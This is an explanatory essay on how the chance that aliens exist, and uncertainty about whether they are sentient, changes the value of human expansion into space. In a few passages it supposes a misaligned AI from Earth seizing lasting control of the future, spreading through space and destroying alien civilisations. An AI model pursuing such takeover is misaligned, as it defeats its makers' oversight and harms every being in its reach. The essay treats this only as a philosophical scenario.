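# How uncertainty about alien sentience changes the value of human expansion into space

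## What does human expansion into space displace?

Human expansion into space means the settlement of distant stars and galaxies by humans, or by biological or digital successors that carry out human aims. It may never happen, but moral philosophers have written about it for more than twenty years because the space within reach is so large that even a small chance of using it well could outweigh everything that happens on Earth. Much of this writing compares a settled universe with an empty one. That comparison is incomplete if intelligent life has arisen elsewhere, because other civilisations may settle the same stars if humans do not.

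The contested region is all the space that an expanding civilisation or AI from Earth would come to hold. Humans or their successors could settle it, aliens could settle it, a misaligned AI could take it, or it could go unused. A misaligned AI here means an AI from Earth that gains lasting control of the future and pursues aims its makers would not endorse. The real outcome could be a mixture, such as aliens in the far half and nobody in the near half, but the four pure cases are enough to show the problem. What humans displace by expanding depends on which of the other three outcomes would have happened otherwise.

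### How to compare the four fates

Nobody knows which fate would follow, so writers on the subject use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives. These writers also compare counterfactually, crediting an act only with the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. If a doctor treats a patient whom a colleague would have treated equally well an hour later, the doctor is credited only with treating the patient an hour sooner.

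These methods leave open what counts as good. On the total view, more good lives make a better world, so two billion happy people are better than one billion equally happy ones. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and someone who holds it might refuse to create a thousand blissful lives if that meant also creating one life of agony. The two views can agree about the value of a hospital but disagree completely about an empty galaxy, which is a missed opportunity on the total view but has nothing wrong with it on a strongly suffering-focused view.

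### Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste

The best-known argument for expansion on the total view is Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom argues that the universe is already losing energy that could have supported "sentient beings living worthwhile lives", and he estimates how many lives are lost by delaying expansion. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom borrows an estimate that very advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and another that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives room for about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. At roughly a century per life, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he repeats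 the calculation with ten billion biological humans per star and still finds a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should still put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would lose only a small fraction of their potential value, whereas failing to expand at all would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years (one per cent of a billion years is ten million). His maxim is "Minimize existential risk!", where an existential risk is one that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, writers who use that phrase today typically mean the loss from failed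 or flawed expansion, rather than the loss from delay that Bostrom meant.

Bostrom's argument starts to rely on the assumption of emptiness when he moves from delay to failure. He defines the disaster by what happens to life from Earth, then counts the loss as though all the region's value went with it. That follows only if nobody else would ever use those stars. He comes close to this problem in a footnote, where he grants that the bigger the region, the less certain we can be that aliens will not have colonised significant parts of it before we get there. But the footnote covers only aliens who arrive before humans. They reduce the size of the region humans could take, since humans could never have had the stars already occupied. Aliens who would come later, because humans stayed away, leave the region as large as before but reduce what the world loses when humans fail to take it.

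*Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum essay on how to define existential risk, notes that if "existential catastrophe" means the loss of humanity's potential, then how bad such a catastrophe is depends on whether other moral agents exist and what they would do with "our part" of the universe. In theory, it might not be bad at all.

In *Astronomical Waste*, a short post on Bostrom's paper, the blogger Peter (2007) thought that Bostrom's conclusion, that safety matters more than speed, would fail only if it were very probable that intelligent life already occupies most of the universe. He had found no plausible argument for so high a probability. If, for illustration, aliens would eventually take nine-tenths of the region and do as much good with it as humans would, human failure would lose a tenth of the value Bostrom counted. Reducing the risk of failure by one percentage point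 would then be worth a delay of one million years instead of ten million, which still makes safety far more important than speed.

### Tabarrok's challenge

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022) challenges the claim that preventing human extinction should come before nearly everything else. Tabarrok supposes that astronomers find strong evidence of intelligent life on a nearby planet. He also assumes, following Derek Parfit, that future value counts as much as present value and, following Peter Singer, that many kinds of being matter morally, including animals and aliens. He reasons that if intelligent life exists so close to us, the galaxy probably holds billions of civilisations. Another civilisation would then take humanity's place if humanity destroyed itself, so most of what humanity gained by expanding would come at the expense of whoever would have expanded instead.

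Tabarrok applies this to a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war also destroys all future value. Tabarrok answers that if aliens exist to create that value instead, the smaller war accounts for most of the harm. He concludes that it makes sense to give up some expected value for safety when humanity is the universe's only hope, but that gambles that could bring either ruin or utopia, such as AI and biotechnology, look better when humanity is replaceable.

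Tabarrok thinks the argument can be made without waiting for telescope evidence. Finding even single-celled life on a nearby planet would raise our estimate of how often intelligence arises. He also relies on the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" theory, which infers from humanity's early appearance in cosmic history that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe. How much of our space they would reach is disputed.

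In one of the better objections in the comments under the essay, William Kiely replied that the gap between Parfit's two wars is still the larger one, because what humanity could create in the solar system alone, with advanced AI, is far greater than what it now creates on Earth each year. He conceded in a note that this would not answer someone already confident that aliens will supply the future value. But the objection has force if the aliens are far away, since nobody would replace what humans would have done during the hundred million years, say, that the aliens need to get here. Charlie Guthmann's comment seems to put the challenge in the right place. He pointed out that the alternative to preventing extinction is usually other work on the long-term future, such as reducing the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, rather than doing nothing. If the two are close in value, the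 existence of aliens could reverse their order by cutting the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten.

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) compares spending a million dollars on public health with spending it on preventing existential catastrophe. Its model includes events that would cancel the difference made by preventing a catastrophe, such as another catastrophe, the evolution of a new intelligent species, or the arrival of an expanding civilisation from elsewhere. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−λt), and the model multiplies the benefits in year t by that probability. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reports that, where humanity goes on to settle the stars, preventing catastrophe is the better option as long as λ is below about 0.000135 per year, which corresponds to an average wait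 of some 7,400 years. Tarsney adds that events after the first hundred million years will almost never change which option is better. Aliens who arrive that late therefore hardly affect the choice between saving lives now and protecting the long-term future, though they do matter when choosing among ways of protecting it.

In a comment on Tabarrok, Greg Colbourn objected to the advice to gamble. He wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AI would spread beyond Earth, and that its victims would include the aliens Tabarrok counts on to replace us. The possibility of aliens makes the cause of human extinction matter, because an asteroid would leave the contested region open to whoever comes next, while an expanding AI may close it.

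The challenge is also weaker for people who reject the total view. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist matter, and it is no loss if a life never begins. Bostrom says that the harm of extinction on this view is the years of life that the living would lose, perhaps forty each on average. They would lose those years whether or not alien civilisations exist.

### Sentience, intelligence and good values

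Tabarrok's replacement argument works only if the aliens who would replace humans matter morally. He defends this assumption by analogy with animals, arguing that people who already care about cows, octopuses and shrimp can hardly exclude advanced aliens without a prejudice he calls "planetism". The analogy holds for aliens that can suffer, since that ability is Singer's reason for including animals. Excluding a civilisation of machines that feel nothing is not planetism, because the same test would exclude such machines if people built them on Earth.

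The relevant property is sentience, the capacity to have experiences, including good and bad ones such as pleasure and pain. Sentience is different from intelligence, the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Hardly anyone thinks a chess program that beats every human player feels anything when it loses, but most people think a mouse can feel pain. It is an open question whether a civilisation could cross interstellar space without containing any sentient beings. If one could, and if nothing can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing, then on the total view a region full of such aliens has the same value as an empty one, and Bostrom's original comparison applies again.

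Tarsney measures value by welfare, yet his imagined philanthropist aims to ensure that the accessible universe "contains an intelligent civilization". An arriving civilisation without sentience would meet that description but add no welfare, so its arrival would not in fact end the good done by saving humanity.

Sentient aliens may not have good values, and an exchange under Tabarrok's essay shows how the questions of sentience and values get mixed up. Ryan Carey suggested that strict utilitarians should welcome the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because aliens able to kill us would already be thriving, so flourishing life would go on without us. A commenter named Linch disagreed. He wrote that we may care about what aliens experience even if they don't share our values, and that they might find it acceptable to torture their children. He added that they might have lost control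 of their own AI, so the signal we picked up could come from a machine. Carey answered that these were two mostly unrelated worries, one about whether the senders are conscious and the other about whether their values are better or worse than ours.

He was right to separate them, because each can occur without the other. Sentient aliens with cruel values could fill a galaxy with misery, which is worse than leaving it empty. Machines that feel nothing might still aim to look after sentient creatures, and might do it well. Sentient aliens might also hand most of their stars over to machines that feel nothing. The value of a settlement therefore depends on how the settlers use their resources and for whom, and knowing whether the founding species was sentient answers only part of that.

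The commenters disagreed about whether humans have an advantage in values. David Mathers thought humans were more likely to produce what we consider valuable, because the idea of value in question is a human one. Another commenter, Arepo, replied that if minds discover value, as they discover mathematics, aliens are as likely to find it as we are, and if value is arbitrary, our own descendants will drift away from our idea of it over billions of years. Such drift would erode a human advantage, but it would not show that humans never had one. Arepo's argument also does not address sentience, since two civilisations could converge on the same moral theory while only one of them was sentient. Geoffrey Miller added that even sentient species may differ in the kinds of experience they have. Tabarrok accepted that his argument depends on humans having about average "quality of sentience", and that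 we have no data on aliens to check this.

What human expansion displaces depends on two quantities. The first is the recovery fraction, r, which is the expected share of the contested region that aliens would take if nothing from Earth did. If r is 0, Bostrom's picture is correct, and if r is 1, aliens eventually settle everything we would have. The second is the sentient share, p, which is the expected share of alien-held resources used by or for minds that have experience.

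The remaining quantity is how much good minus bad experience comes from a given amount of matter and energy. Bostrom called it a weak assumption that human lives in space would be worth living, because a civilisation able to colonise a supercluster could also provide decent conditions. Such a civilisation might still not provide them. Even Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, begin by acknowledging that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it. In an essay from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, the priority of preventing extinction depends on human survival and interstellar colonisation having a highly positive expected value. We know far less about aliens. A high recovery fraction and a high sentient share both weaken the case for human expansion if alien lives would be good, but strengthen it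 if alien lives would be mostly miserable and ours would not.

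## How likely is it that spacefaring aliens and their machines feel nothing?

Any estimate of what share of advanced species is sentient has to start from one example, our own. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought it two or three times as likely that few advanced alien races are sentient as that many are. Those odds assume that his models of the mind contain no huge mistakes. He put the chance that they do at about 1/4, and did not know what he would estimate in that case. He called his numbers rough and off the cuff, and doubted that a single middle estimate would tell anyone much.

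### Is experience an accident of human evolution?

Soares suspects that humans have experience because of how our ancestors happened to evolve. In his view, a brain can model the world, represent its own state and choose effective actions without feeling anything. Experience comes from further machinery, which he thinks includes at least one sloppy mental shortcut. A species with a different history could become just as capable without that shortcut.

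Soares thinks people make a mistake when they see an animal flinch and infer that it feels what they would feel, and he illustrates the mistake with sneezing. Suppose people silently say "I sneezed" to themselves after every sneeze, and this inner remark is what matters morally. Someone who sees a dog sneeze might conclude that the dog makes the remark too, because dogs and humans sneeze for the same ancestral reasons. But the shared ancestry explains only the sneeze, and the remark needs its own explanation. He adds that our empathy is overactive, since we readily imagine rich inner lives for stick figures in comic strips. Empathy works well between humans because we have similar brains, genes and histories, but we would share none of these with aliens.

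The sneezing example shows that similar behaviour can come from different underlying processes. To justify odds of 1:3, Soares also needs an account of what the extra machinery is and a reason to think it is rare. He says he has fragments of such an account but does not present them, so readers cannot check the most important step.

Other animals may be evidence against Soares's view. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. If octopuses feel pain, then either experience goes back to that ancestor or it evolved at least twice. In either case, it doesn't look like a quirk of the human line. Soares could reply that people who attribute pain to octopuses are repeating the mistake about the dog.

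### What the time machine proves

To make an unfeeling but powerful agent easier to imagine, Soares describes a time machine that performs a random sequence of actions, checks whether a chosen outcome has occurred, and, if it has not, resets time and tries another random sequence. If the chosen outcome is a universe full of paperclips, the only history that survives is one in which random actions happened to produce factories, spacecraft and good defences. An onlooker would think a brilliant planner had done this, although the machine never plans, learns or reflects.

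Soares describes a machine that steers the world into a complicated state through unlimited retries. He grants that nobody could build it, but the example does show that a process can, in principle, do this without experience. But it gives no indication of how often evolution produces unfeeling agents, because living things get no retries, and an animal has to remember, predict and learn instead.

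The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, make a similar point about "Blockheads", imaginary beings that behave exactly like an intelligent organism but lack its mental capacities. They argue that Blockheads could never evolve, because the obvious way to act reliably as if you have a long-term memory is to have one. The same reasoning rules out the time machine as a model of a spacefaring species, but not the kind of alien Soares has in mind, which has memory, foresight and a sense of itself and still feels nothing.

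### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should assume, until we learn otherwise, that spacefaring aliens are conscious. By "conscious" they mean having any experience at all, so a being that saw colours but never felt pleasure or pain would qualify. Their argument extends the Copernican principle from cosmology, that we should not assume without evidence that we occupy a special place in the universe.

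Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober call a being "behaviourally sophisticated" if its behaviour shows that it can pursue complex goals, communicate in complex ways and cooperate. They assume that such beings arise independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies, and think the true number is probably far higher. They argue that if humans were the only ones with experience, or among a handful, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if we had found ourselves at the exact centre of the universe. They conclude that we should assume experience is not so rare among such beings.

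One objection is that everything is special in some way. Any five playing cards make an improbable hand, but only a few hands, such as a royal flush, would make us suspect the dealer. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that being conscious is like holding a royal flush, because many philosophers consider consciousness the most valuable thing there is, and even people who disagree would be dismayed to learn they were about to lose it permanently.

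But we could be a little lucky to be conscious without that being suspicious. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that perhaps only 10% of behaviourally sophisticated beings are conscious. In a follow-up draft, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, they say that the principle does not imply that most are. They suggest that we would be strikingly lucky if the figure were 2% and less so if it were 20%, and they then assume it is at least 20%. This counts against a universe in which almost nobody else feels anything, but it does not establish whether the figure is 20% or 90%.

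They appeal to simplicity to get from the claim that some advanced species are conscious to a general presumption. If some are conscious and others are not, an important difference between them should explain why. Unless we have found such a difference, we should treat any behaviourally sophisticated species as conscious. We would have grounds for doubt if an alien could not learn flexibly or turned out to be solid wood inside.

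Soares could answer that his extra machinery is the important difference, and that it need not be visible from outside. How likely aliens are to feel anything then depends largely on what experience does for a creature and whether something else could do the same job. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that even some philosophers who deny that consciousness can be defined by its function expect it to accompany something functionally important in evolved creatures. If those philosophers are right, evolution elsewhere would be more likely to produce consciousness too. Soares accepts that experience affects what humans do, including what he writes about it, but he thinks a mind could be just as capable without it. In that case, evolution elsewhere might produce equally capable minds that feel nothing.

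There is also a selection problem, because an unconscious species would not find itself to be anything, so we can only find ourselves to be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that the principle cannot help with this question if the comparison includes only conscious observers, since that already excludes unfeeling aliens. They suggest defining observers by behaviour, so that an unfeeling species with telescopes would also count.

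People who agree about biology could still reach very different estimates because they disagree about the comparison group. Suppose, for illustration, that either 90% or 5% of advanced species are sentient, and that before considering our own case we think 5% is three times as likely as 90%. If we are a random draw from all advanced species, a sentient draw is 18 times as likely in the 90% universe, so the odds become 6:1 in favour of 90%. The expected share of sentient species is then about 0.78. If we are a random draw from sentient species only, we learn nothing from being sentient, and 5% remains three times as likely. Soares already knew he was sentient when he gave his odds, so we should not simply multiply them by 18.

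Pober and Schwitzgebel also argue in the follow-up draft that experience does not depend on our particular chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but they cite an estimate of 10⁵⁴ possible sets made from the same elements. They also discuss the possibility of life in sulphuric acid, where silicon might play some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen play in our bodies. If conscious species are at all common, it would be surprising if they all shared our chemistry. This makes it easier to believe that organisms with a different chemistry feel, but it does not settle whether computers can.

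### Schneider's machines

In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020, first published in Nautilus in 2016), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that most of the advanced intelligence in the universe may belong to machines. She thinks a species able to build machines more intelligent than itself will probably give way to them, because computer chips run at billions of cycles per second while neurons peak at about 200, and because machines survive interstellar travel much better than bodies do. Judging by human history, she thinks the change might take only a few hundred years. If so, a civilisation that lasts for billions of years is biological for only a very small part of that time, and p depends mainly on whether the machines feel.

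Schneider gives several reasons why alien machines might not be conscious. Silicon may be unable to support consciousness. Even if it can, the properties that make a machine intelligent may differ from those that make it conscious, so someone would have to add consciousness deliberately. Engineers might prefer not to, since a company that accidentally built a sentient robot could be accused of slavery. Finally, consciousness may be inefficient. Humans need conscious attention mostly for new and difficult tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it. A superintelligence that had mastered everything would likewise hardly need it for any task.

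She does not put a probability on any of this, and she has been more optimistic elsewhere. Her earlier chapter *Alien Minds* says that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious, and in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA* (2015) she says that AI can be conscious. In Edge's *The Future of the Mind* she calls her approach "wait-and-see". The 2016 essay is best read as a list of ways alien machines might turn out to feel nothing.

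Schwitzgebel answered the efficiency argument within weeks, in the blog post *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016). He doubted that a superintelligence would ever run out of new problems. Mathematics has problems of unlimited difficulty, and an AI with intelligent rivals would always gain by being slightly cleverer than they are. He also noted that many scientific theories link consciousness to sharing information widely within a system, which a large AI would need to do to coordinate its parts.

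Two commenters found weak points in his reply. One expected the first superintelligence in any region to prevent rivals from arising, which would remove the competition that Schwitzgebel relied on. He answered that distant parts of a large enough region could not coordinate and might split into competing intelligences. That seems right for a civilisation spread over many galaxies, where messages take millions of years. The other, who builds AI architectures, could not see why code for sharing information would produce experience, since it looks much like code for recognising objects. Schwitzgebel conceded that sharing information is not enough for consciousness, and said he meant it only as a sign of consciousness in systems that are already serious candidates.

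Schneider's worry that silicon may not support experience is harder to test than she suggests. She proposes watching for lost experience when doctors replace parts of a patient's brain with chips. If the patient lost some kind of experience, that would be evidence that the chips could not support it. But if a chip did everything the original tissue did, the patient would go on reporting normal experience whether or not any remained. If the chip did less, the loss might show only that it was a poor copy. Pober and Schwitzgebel think a chip probably could not copy a neuron exactly, because neurons respond to so many chemical and structural details. That would suggest that a chip cannot have an experience just like ours, but it might still have some other kind.

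Pober would presume that present-day computer chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, but Schwitzgebel sees no reason to rule out silicon once we accept that consciousness does not require our own biology.

Their joint paper makes an exception for "consciousness mimics", systems whose signs of consciousness are best explained by an audience's reaction to them. A toy that says "hello" is one, and they think today's language models are too, since developers train them to reproduce human text. We should not infer feelings from such signs without further evidence. They see no reason to expect alien probes to be mimics, because a probe needs to explore, repair itself and respond to emergencies, and has no audience to please. They would therefore presume that a sophisticated alien probe is conscious. Schneider's reasons for doubt still apply to the probe,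 since none of them depends on mimicry.

### Sentient founders, unfeeling successors

If Schneider is right that machines take over from their makers in most civilisations, sentient makers might choose machines that feel nothing, either because they prefer them or because they cannot tell which machines feel. In his 2026 book draft *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues that humans will build thousands or millions of AI systems before knowing whether they are conscious. Alien engineers could face the same difficulty, and a species that guessed wrong might replace itself with unfeeling machines while believing it had secured its future.

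Unfeeling founders might also create minds that feel. Soares gives natural selection as a real example of an optimiser without experience, and it produced us. Even his time machine could select a history in which sentient workers make the paperclips. An unfeeling species might breed animals, run detailed simulations of living things or build machines that happened to be sentient because those machines did some job well. Schneider hopes that a benevolent species would create sentient machines on purpose, but a species wouldn't need to be benevolent to create them.

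Whether alien civilisations had sentient founders can be a poor guide to how much of their resources they use for minds that feel. Suppose, for illustration, that civilisations with sentient founders hold 90% of alien-held resources and use 30% of their share for minds that feel, while civilisations with unfeeling founders use 10% of theirs that way. The fraction of all alien-held resources used for minds that feel is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28. If civilisations with sentient founders held only 20% of the resources, but every civilisation used 80% of its resources for minds that feel, the fraction would be 0.8.

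### From odds to a sentient share

Soares gives odds on "many" against "few" but doesn't define either word, so we have to make assumptions to turn the odds into a value for p. If, for illustration, "many" means that 90% of advanced alien races are sentient and "few" means that 5% are, then odds of 1:3 (a probability of 1/4 for "many" and 3/4 for "few") give an expected share of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.26. Odds of 1:2 give about 0.33.

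These figures do not account for the 1/4 chance that Soares's models contain huge mistakes. He gives no estimate for that case, so let the share be 0.5 there, again for illustration. At odds of 1:3, the overall share is then 0.75 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.32.

| Soares's odds on "many" | Probability of "many" | Expected share if his models are sound | Expected share after allowing for mistakes |
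|---|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Later calculations use the midpoint, 0.35, as the working value of p. Only the odds and the 1/4 come from Soares. The 90%, the 5% and the 0.5 are illustrative. Someone who thinks Schwitzgebel and Pober are probably right if Soares is wrong might use 0.9 instead of 0.5, which would raise the two results to about 0.42 and 0.48.

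The calculation also treats a share of races as a share of resources, so 0.35 may be too high. Soares's "wild" guess is that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and he expects nearly all such AIs to feel nothing. If those AIs held a third of all alien-held resources and none of them felt anything, and if p were 0.35 for the rest, the overall share would fall to about 0.23. It would fall further if the surviving species deliberately handed most of their stars to unfeeling machines, and it would rise if the machines turned out to feel after all.

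## How much of our space would aliens settle if we did not?

The sentient share matters only if aliens would reach the stars that humans leave alone. Nobody has found an alien, so every estimate of the recovery fraction, r, comes from a model of how often expanding civilisations arise and how fast they spread. These models are checked against the fact that we see no such civilisations. The estimates range from almost 0 to almost 1, mostly because of a philosophical disagreement about what we can infer from our own existence.

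### What an empty sky rules out

In a 2019 model of this question, Lukas Finnveden first asks how common expanding civilisations could be, given that none has reached the Milky Way. Suppose a civilisation from any of N Earth-like planets could have got here by now, and a fraction f of such planets produce a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. The chance that none has arrived is (1 − f)^N, or very nearly e^(−Nf), where Nf is the expected number of arrivals. If Nf is 10, that chance is about 1 in 22,000, so we can nearly rule out values that high.

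We cannot rule out low values in the same way. If f were a trillion times smaller, the sky would look just as empty.

Astronomers in the G-HAT survey searched infrared data for galaxies where a civilisation had turned most of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious case. As *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out, this counts against conspicuous civilisations but does not exclude machines that expand quietly. Finnveden's main calculation does not need to rule out such machines in other galaxies, because it assumes only that no aliens have reached ours. If aliens are already here and hiding, his model fails, and humans may have little unclaimed space to expand into.

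### The self-indication assumption

Finnveden uses the self-indication assumption (SIA) to get a lower limit on f. Under SIA, we reason as if we were a random draw from all possible observers, weighting each possible world by its probability. A world with ten times as many observers in our position therefore becomes ten times as likely, relative to the others, once we take our own existence into account.

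The table shows the effect on four hypotheses that start out equally likely. The hypotheses are illustrative.

| Expected arrivals by now (Nf) | Chance that none has arrived | Probability given an empty sky | Probability after applying SIA as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 44% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 40% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 16% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002% | 0.1% |

SIA favours crowded universes, but the absence of visible aliens is evidence against them, so most of the probability ends up near Nf = 1. Without SIA, the hypotheses on which life is rarest get the most probability, and adding even rarer ones to the list would shift most of the probability to them. People who reject SIA often argue that in a large enough universe someone like us would exist however rare life was, so our existence is no evidence that life is common.

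SIA also lowers the probability that humans will expand at all. In Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), the rate at which expanding civilisations appear is the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, multiplied by the probability q that one of them goes on to expand. SIA raises the first factor, but we see no expanding civilisations, which limits the product, so q has to be small. But r hardly changes, because it depends on the product. If q were ten times as high, civilisations at our stage would have to be about ten times as rare.

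### Finnveden's 95% and 70%

Finnveden then simulated the spread of civilisations through a sphere of about 400 billion galaxies, which he represented with about 100,000 random points. The simulation covers the first 60 billion years or so after the Big Bang. At each step, a point may produce a civilisation, with a probability that depends on f and on how fast planets are forming. The civilisation spreads at 80% of the speed of light and claims every point it reaches first. Finnveden compares the dates on which civilisations claim points with the dates on which ships from Earth would reach those points if they left now.

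On average across the values of f that SIA favours, aliens would already have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time ships from Earth arrived. In his summary, Finnveden estimates that other civilisations would eventually reach around 70% of the remaining 5%, and that the other 30% would stay empty. The base case in the body of his essay gives 64% and 36%.

The share of reachable galaxies that aliens hold before we arrive affects how much is at stake in human expansion, but r determines how much aliens lose for each galaxy we settle. Suppose humans could reach 1,000 galaxies, and aliens would hold 950 of them before we arrived, whatever we did. The other 50 are contested. If aliens would eventually take 35 of those if we stayed at home, r is 0.7. If aliens held only 500 galaxies when we arrived, the same r would mean that they eventually took 350 of the 500 contested galaxies if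 we stayed at home. Human expansion would have ten times as much at stake, but each galaxy humans settled would still leave aliens with 0.7 fewer galaxies on average.

The 95% figure affects how much is at stake, while the 70% figure determines r. Finnveden thinks the 95% hardly matters for choosing between causes today, since a factor of 20 is small next to our uncertainty about the size of the future, which spans tens of orders of magnitude. The 70% matters more because it changes the value of ensuring that humans expand at all relative to the value of making their expansion go better.

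The average behind r must give more weight to universes where humans would get more space. At the middle value of f, Earth is first to only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and aliens would eventually reach almost all of that. The 5% average comes mostly from emptier universes, where we get more space and aliens would recover a smaller share of it. Suppose two universes are equally likely. In one we get 0.5% and aliens would recover all of it, and in the other we get 10% and they would recover half. On average, we get 5.25% and aliens would recover 2.75%. The share to use when adding up value is therefore 2.75/5.25, or about 0.52, rather than 0.75, the simple average of the two shares.

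Finnveden's result depends less on his assumptions than one might expect. If ships are faster, more civilisations could have reached us by now, so the empty sky implies that civilisations are rarer, but each of them also covers more ground. These two effects cancel as long as ships can keep up their speed. If ships start at 80% of light speed and never reaccelerate, the share of our space that aliens would settle falls to 51%. The timing of planets and civilisations matters more. If habitable planets formed early and civilisations arise quickly on them, the empty sky is stronger evidence that civilisations are rare, and the share is 49%. If planets formed late and civilisations take longer to arise, it is 81%. In a comment under his essay, Finnveden said he was fairly willing to believe a figure between 30% and 95%. His main doubts were whether travel between galaxies is possible at all and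 whether life might have become common quite suddenly.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, give a different argument for a high r. They suppose that life must complete several "hard steps" to produce a civilisation, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps in time T grows as Tⁿ. With n = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Since many small stars will shine for trillions of years, we would expect nearly all civilisations to arise in the distant future, which makes humanity look surprisingly early.

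They explain this with a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand until they meet one another, and once they have filled a region, no newcomer can arise there and see an empty sky. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky, as we do, must therefore have appeared before the universe filled up.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and his co-authors estimate the first, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. If all the hard steps happen within a planet's habitable period, the gaps between them and the time left after the last one should on average be equal. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, out of a total of about 5.4 billion, which suggests roughly four steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of the start of that period, which suggests twelve. They estimate the rate at which grabby civilisations arise by assuming that today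 is a typical date for one to arise. They estimate how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that we see no large, altered patches of sky. If they expanded slowly, we should see such patches. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so there is little time to see them coming.

They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. This implies an r near 1. Hanson writes in a blog post, *What Is At Stake?*, that such aliens will control the whole universe within a billion years. When a commenter asked what fraction of the accessible universe aliens would colonise if humans never became grabby, the reply was that aliens "will eventually take ALL of space".

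The word "all" relies on a simplification. Hanson and colleagues mostly model an expanding universe in which a civilisation that keeps up its speed eventually reaches every galaxy. The real universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. This makes little difference if aliens are as close as Hanson thinks, since their borders would meet long before the galaxies between them became unreachable. If aliens are much rarer, it leaves permanent gaps between their territories.

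### Cook's extension

Tristan Cook extended the model in 2022 and tested it under several ways of reasoning from our own existence. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1% for all three starting distributions he used. He also tried the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we reason as if we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, such as all those in civilisations at our stage. Under SSA, the chance that we are alone was between 68% and 95%.

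This was a surprise, because Cook thinks Hanson and his co-authors had implicitly used SSA. SSA favours theories on which our early date is typical, and a deadline set by aliens would make it typical. Our date would also be typical if planets around small, long-lived stars never produced advanced life, and Cook found that SSA favoured this explanation more. After Hanson replied to the criticism, Cook made further calculations. In one, which assumed five hard steps, our situation was about 2,000 times as likely if planets stay habitable for at most 5 billion years as if some stay habitable for 10,000 billion years and aliens set the deadline.

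Hanson and his co-authors had objected that ruling out small stars assumes advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Life on ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of the problems that small stars cause. Cook agrees that the habitability of planets around small stars is crucial under SSA, since someone certain that these planets can support advanced life should expect aliens after all. A discovery about small stars could therefore change r a great deal under SSA but hardly at all under SIA.

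### Riché's 84%

In 2025 Maxime Riché proposed the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, which holds that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one of them. His best guess is that others would claim 84% or more of the resources humanity's descendants would otherwise hold. He got this number by measuring the area under a curve in one of Cook's published graphs, which implied that about 16% of our share would go unclaimed if we did not exist. He treats Finnveden's 64% as the conservative estimate. The 84% figure covers only how much space aliens would take. He separately suggests that they would create about as much value with it as our descendants would.

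The 84% also depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world and so counts what a choice indicates as well as what it causes. If exact copies of you face the same choice on distant planets, your choice indicates what they will all choose, so under this theory you should weigh the results of all those choices together.

More copies of us exist in universes where civilisations are common, so those universes count for more in the decision. Finnveden, who prefers this decision-theoretic approach to SIA, notes that the two always recommend the same actions on the total view. Unlike SIA, the decision-theoretic approach doesn't require anyone to believe that aliens are common, so someone could think we are probably alone and still act as if aliens would settle most of our space if we did not.

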